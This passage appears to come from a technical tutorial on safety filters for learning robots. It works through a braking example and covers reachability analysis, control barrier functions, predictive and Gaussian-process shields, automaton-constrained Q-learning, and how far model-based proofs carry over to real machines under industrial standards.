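It is easy to find some invariant region. In a room where nothing else moves, the positions in which the robot stands still form one, but a robot confined to it is safe only because it does nothing useful. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. The designer therefore wants the largest invariant region without bad states, which corresponds to the winning region of a finite shield.

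### Braking before a wall

Suppose that a warehouse robot drives straight towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance $x$ from the wall and its speed $v$. It can speed up or slow down by at most 2 m/s², and the filter checks it every 0.1 seconds. With a maximum deceleration of $b$, stopping takes $v^2/(2b)$ metres, so the largest safe region is

$$\Omega = \{(x,v) : v \ge 0,\; x \ge v^2/(2b)\}.$$

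At 2 m/s the robot needs 1 metre. If it holds an acceleration $a$ for one cycle of length $\Delta t$, it stays in the region when

$$x - v\,\Delta t - \tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v + a\,\Delta t)^2}{2b}.$$

The filter must refuse every acceleration that fails this test. At 2 m/s, these are:

| Distance to the wall | Accelerations to refuse |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | none |
| 1.3 m | above 0.93 m/s² |
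| 1.2 m | above 0 |
| 1.1 m | above −0.98 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | everything except full braking |
| 0.9 m | the robot can no longer avoid the wall |

In the last row, the robot has not yet touched anything, but it will hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s even with full braking.

The check works because full braking is a backup that is sure to succeed from anywhere in the region. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version for any filter that passes an action only if a known backup controller could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If the robot starts in a state where the backup works, it stays safe whatever the learner proposes. The backup may never have to run, but it must remain available. Filters differ in how they check that it will be available and in what they do when it won't be.

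### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the largest region. Its inputs are the dynamics $f$, the disturbance range $D$ and a margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in bad states. A program works backwards over $H$ steps, starting with $V_H = g$:

$$V_k(s) = \min\Bigl\{\,g(s),\; \max_a \min_{w\in D} V_{k+1}\bigl(f(s,a,w)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

This is the safety game of a finite shield with the disturbance as the opponent, except that the result is a distance instead of just "lost" or "not lost". As $H$ grows, the result approaches $V(s)$, the smallest margin that the robot can guarantee for the rest of time. The largest safe region is the set where $V(s) \ge 0$. For the braking robot, $V = x - v^2/(2b)$, the gap that full braking would leave.

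While the robot drives, the filter computes what $V$ would be after the proposed action under the worst disturbance. If $V$ would be at least 0, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that keeps $V$ highest.

Such a filter blocks as little as possible, but it intervenes late and brakes hard. Suppose the learner always proposes full acceleration and the robot is 1.31 metres from the wall, approaching it at 2 m/s. The filter brakes fully for three cycles, lets the robot accelerate for one, and then brakes fully until the robot stops 1 cm from the wall. Hsu and colleagues warn of this kind of chatter near the boundary.

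A worse problem is the size of the calculation. The program stores $V$ on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. A drone has 12: three for position, three for orientation, and six for how fast each of those changes. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger robots, but a filter that relies on such a network alone has no safety guarantee.

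### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives up the largest region in exchange for a simpler and smoother correction. The designer supplies the dynamics and a smooth function $h(s)$ that is at least 0 in a chosen safe region and negative outside it. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -k\,h(s),$$

where $\dot h(s,a)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$ and $k$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the region $h$ may fall quickly, and at the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. The general definition replaces $k\,h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is 0 at 0.

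If the learner proposes $a_0$, the filter applies the nearest action that satisfies the inequality:

$$\min_a \tfrac12 \lVert a - a_0 \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\bigl(m(s) + B(s)\,a\bigr) \ge -k\,h(s).$$

Here $m(s)$ is how the state would change without any action, and $B(s)\,a$ is the effect of the action. Because the action enters linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every cycle. For example, with two motors, if the proposed action is $(1, 1)$ and the inequality simplifies to $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, the filter applies $(0.5, 0.5)$.

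For the braking robot, take $h = x - v^2/(2b)$. Then $\dot h = -v(1 + a/b)$, and the inequality becomes

$$a \le b\Bigl(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\Bigr).$$

With $k = 2$ per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter starts to limit acceleration 3 metres from the wall. At 2 metres it no longer lets the robot speed up, at 1.5 metres it requires braking at 1 m/s², and at 1 metre it requires full braking. At the same speed, the reachability filter does not intervene until the robot is 1.42 metres from the wall.

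The method most often fails because of a poor choice of $h$. The filter cannot use $h = x$ to correct the robot's acceleration, because the rate of change of $x$ is $-v$, which contains no acceleration. If a designer assumes the robot can brake at 3 m/s² when it can only brake at 2 m/s², no available action satisfies the inequality at the boundary, and the quadratic program has no solution. The proof also assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. If it does so every 0.1 seconds instead, $k$ has to be below 10 per second, and Hsu and colleagues note that practical filters add a small extra margin.

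Nobody has a general method for constructing $h$ for complex robots. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024), a tutorial on flying, legged and wheeled robots, builds their barrier functions from those of much simpler models. A designer might treat a walking robot as a point with a speed. The guarantee for the real robot then depends on how closely its legs follow the speed that the filter chose for the point.

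The reachability value $V$ is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth, as in the braking example. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses both methods in a filter for human drivers in motorsport. The filter changes the driver's inputs as little as possible and needs no model of the driver's intentions. According to Princeton, it produced smoother inputs and less jerk than a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, and drivers were more satisfied with it. But the filter learns its value function from data, so its safety depends on how well that function matches the car.

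### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks each proposed action while the robot runs, which avoids computing a region in advance for every state the robot might visit. It needs a model, a backup controller and a small region known to be safe, such as all positions at rest. At each cycle it simulates the proposed action for one step and the backup for the steps after. If the simulated robot reaches the small region within $H$ steps without entering a bad state, the filter allows the action. If not, the backup takes over, and it is sure to work because the filter checked it from this state one cycle earlier.

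A poor backup makes the robot slow. If the backup brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2, the robot needs 2 metres instead of 1 to stop from 2 m/s. A short horizon also slows the robot. With $H = 6$ and cycles of 0.1 seconds, the robot has five cycles to brake at 2 m/s², so the filter limits it to 1 m/s, even in an empty hall.

A more flexible version plans a new backup in every cycle. It searches for a sequence of actions that ends in the safe region and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learner proposed. If the search fails, the robot follows the rest of its last successful plan. This method allows more actions than a fixed backup does, but solving an optimisation problem in each cycle can take too long for a robot with many joints.

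Both versions fail if the robot moves differently from the simulation. The program covers bounded errors by simulating a set of possible states instead of one. For example, if the brakes decelerate the robot at between 1.5 and 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s stops after 1 to 1.33 metres, so the full 1.33 metres ahead must be clear.

The same idea works when the robot has no map of the building. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot is safe if it can always stop within the floor that its sensors have already shown to be free. A robot that can brake at 2 m/s² and has 1 metre of clear floor in view may drive at up to 2 m/s. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and that the sensors never report an obstacle as free floor.

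Even a stationary robot may come into contact with people moving nearby. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) know of no straightforward way to keep the predictive guarantee when obstacles move. They note that designers often weaken the specification so that unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count. If the robot instead assumes the worst about every passer-by, it may find no safe move and freeze.

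### Learning behind a filter

Like a finite shield, a filter can replace an unsafe action or offer the learner only safe ones. It can also project an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one, as a barrier function does. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, so the learner tries actions at the edge far more often than actions in the middle. Choosing the replacement at random from the safe actions spreads exploration evenly.

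They compared the methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is the simplest, and penalizing the agent each time the filter intervened improved learning further. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, such a penalty reduced performance, so designers have to test it on their own task.

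### Recovery with a learned model

All these filters need a model of the robot's dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that learns this model while the robot runs. A Gaussian process predicts how an action will change the robot's state. The prediction is a bell curve, and its spread is wide where the robot has little experience.

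The method is a predictive filter that uses this model. The designer still supplies a simple linear backup controller and an invariant region for it. At step $t$ the program predicts the state after the proposed action and after each of up to $N$ backup steps, and draws an ellipsoid around each prediction. The action passes if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last lies in the backup controller's region. The size of the ellipsoids depends on a tolerance $\epsilon_t$, and the probability of a violation over the whole run is at most the sum of these tolerances.

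Calculating the ellipsoids by formula avoids much simulation. Checking a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence by sampling would require $\ln(0.01)/\ln(1-10^{-5}) \approx 460{,}000$ simulated runs per decision. Goodall quotes the same formula but gives 46,000, which is too low by a factor of ten.

The guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning that its errors stay in proportion to its stated spread, and the true distributions are close to bell curves. The ellipsoids' size is also based on the bell curve of a single variable, which keeps the risk of breaking one limit at one moment within $\epsilon_t$. A check covers several limits and many steps, so the combined risk can exceed $\epsilon_t$.

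The next table compares the method with four others in simulation. Each entry gives the probability of staying safe at the end of training and then the return, averaged over five runs. The two predictive shields use the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Predictive shield | Dynamic predictive shield | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
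| Cart-pole, balance | 1.000; 200 | 1.000; 200 | 1.000; 200 | 1.000; 200 | 0.910; 188 |
| Cart-pole, reach a target speed | 1.000; 30.7 | 1.000; 43.2 | 1.000; 65.1 | 0.980; 152.0 | 0.811; 171.0 |
| Mountain car | 1.000; 91.3 | 1.000; 85.1 | 1.000; 81.2 | 0.995; −30.4 | 0.884; 73.2 |
| Obstacle, harder placement | 1.000; 22.9 | 1.000; −1.8 | 1.000; 20.2 | 0.939; 15.3 | 0; 34.2 |
| Hopper | 1.000; 1,000 | 1.000; 1,000 | 1.000; 1,000 | 0.976; 1,005 | 0; 624 |

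On the harder cart-pole task, where a cart must move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned about a fifth of CPO's return. Having to learn the dynamics explains only part of this loss, since shields that knew the dynamics exactly did little better. The main cause was probably backup controllers that could recover the pole's balance from too few states. The theorem guarantees a safety probability of 0.98 on this task. CPO achieved the same probability in the test, but it had no guarantee, and its result was known only after training.

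On the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the backup controller and to the size of the region that the team could verify for it.

The table also leaves out the start of training. The program begins with random experience, and the shield let some violations through until the Gaussian process was well calibrated. On a real robot, somebody would have to collect that first experience safely.

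### Automaton-constrained Q-learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) builds the idea behind reachability into the learner, without a filter or a model. The robot has to follow a rule about sequences of events, such as "reach shelf 1, then shelf 2, and never touch the wall". As usual, an automaton tracks the robot's progress. It also gives the learner the next goal and the safety conditions for the current stage, so an area can be forbidden until the robot reaches the first goal and open afterwards.

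The learner judges a path by its least safe moment. At each step $t$, a margin $m_t$ is positive if the current safety condition holds and negative if the robot breaks it. The constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_t m_t\bigr] > 0.$$

A limit on total cost can allow a short violation. If each step inside an obstacle costs 1 and the limit is 10, a path that spends five steps there still meets the limit. If safety is instead measured by the minimum over all steps, a single unsafe step makes the whole path unsafe.

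The program learns two functions, one for reward and one for safety. The safety estimate $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ moves towards

$$\gamma_s \min\bigl\{m,\; Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\bigr\} + (1-\gamma_s)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the margin of the current step, $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\gamma_s$ rises towards 1 during training. The policy then takes the action with the highest reward estimate among those whose safety estimate is above 0.

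Manganaris and colleagues prove that both functions converge to their optimal values with probability 1. The safety guarantee holds only at these optimal values, not during training, when the robot picks some actions at random and relies on safety estimates that may still be wrong. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, but the experiments used neural networks on robots with continuous motion.

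Even at the optimum, the constraint applies only to the average over runs. If nine runs in ten have a smallest margin of 0.5 and the tenth reaches −1, the average is 0.35 and the constraint holds, although a tenth of the runs are unsafe. This cannot happen if the robot always starts from the same state and both its movements and its policy are deterministic.

In simulation, the method outperformed earlier ones. On the task of reaching a goal while avoiding an area, the final policies succeeded in 100% of episodes for a moving point, 95% for a quadcopter and 85% for a four-legged robot. A method that applied a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step succeeded in 0%, 15% and 9%. Replacing the minimum with the usual sum of costs reduced success on the tasks with safety rules from 75% to 5%. Success required both staying safe and reaching the goals, so a failure is not always a safety violation.

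The team then trained a policy to move the gripper of a UR5e, an arm with six joints, to three points in a storage cabinet without touching the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. The team also ran it on the real arm, in a cabinet that matched the simulated one exactly. They report that this worked but don't say how many real trials they ran.

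### Proofs about a model and tests on a machine

Every proof in this section concerns a model of the robot. If the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of the modelled 2, a robot that starts full braking 1 metre from the wall at 2 m/s hits it at 1 m/s, even though the filter has done what the proof requires. With a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot would travel another 20 cm before braking. The guarantee applies to the real robot only if the model's disturbance range includes everything the robot does. Krasowski and colleagues regard methods of this kind as inapplicable where no such model exists.

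Physical experiments are scarce. Krasowski and colleagues collected 47 works on provably safe learning and marked only about half a dozen as including them. Hsu and colleagues show a four-legged robot whose filter kept it from falling when a person kicked it, and a quadrotor that learned to hover in wind with a reachability backup. The calculation behind the quadrotor's backup covers winds up to an assumed strength. The four-legged robot's filter uses a learned policy, so withstanding those kicks does not bound the risk from others.

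Models also need to be checked against the physical robot. The manufacturer's model of the humanoid that Muraccioli and colleagues tested had the wrong mass, so a filter that used this model to predict the effect of a motor command would have based its predictions on the wrong mass.

Filters could also check the movements proposed by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Because a filter checks only the proposed movement, it can work with any network. But it needs the distance to an obstacle as a number with a known error, which a camera image does not supply. Hsu and colleagues list connecting such rich sensor data to proofs about physical dynamics as an open problem.

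Industrial safety standards require evidence about the machine as well as the model. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, describe the risk as a product:

$$\text{rate of hazardous behaviour} \times P(\text{critical event}) \times P(\text{no control}) \times P(\text{severe harm}),$$

where each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. Suppose that a robot behaves hazardously once in 10 hours, that 1% of these cases become critical, that the robot fails to regain control in 10% of those, and that 10% of the failures cause severe harm. The result is one severe injury in 100,000 hours. A filter that reduces the failures to regain control from 10% to 0.1% makes it one in 10 million.

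The manufacturer still has to show that the 0.1% figure is correct. Testing alone can rarely do this. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles. A proof can replace much of that driving, but only within the operating conditions for which the designer built the filter. The standards therefore also require the machine to detect when it is about to leave those conditions and then reach a safe state, usually through a prepared manoeuvre such as a controlled stop.
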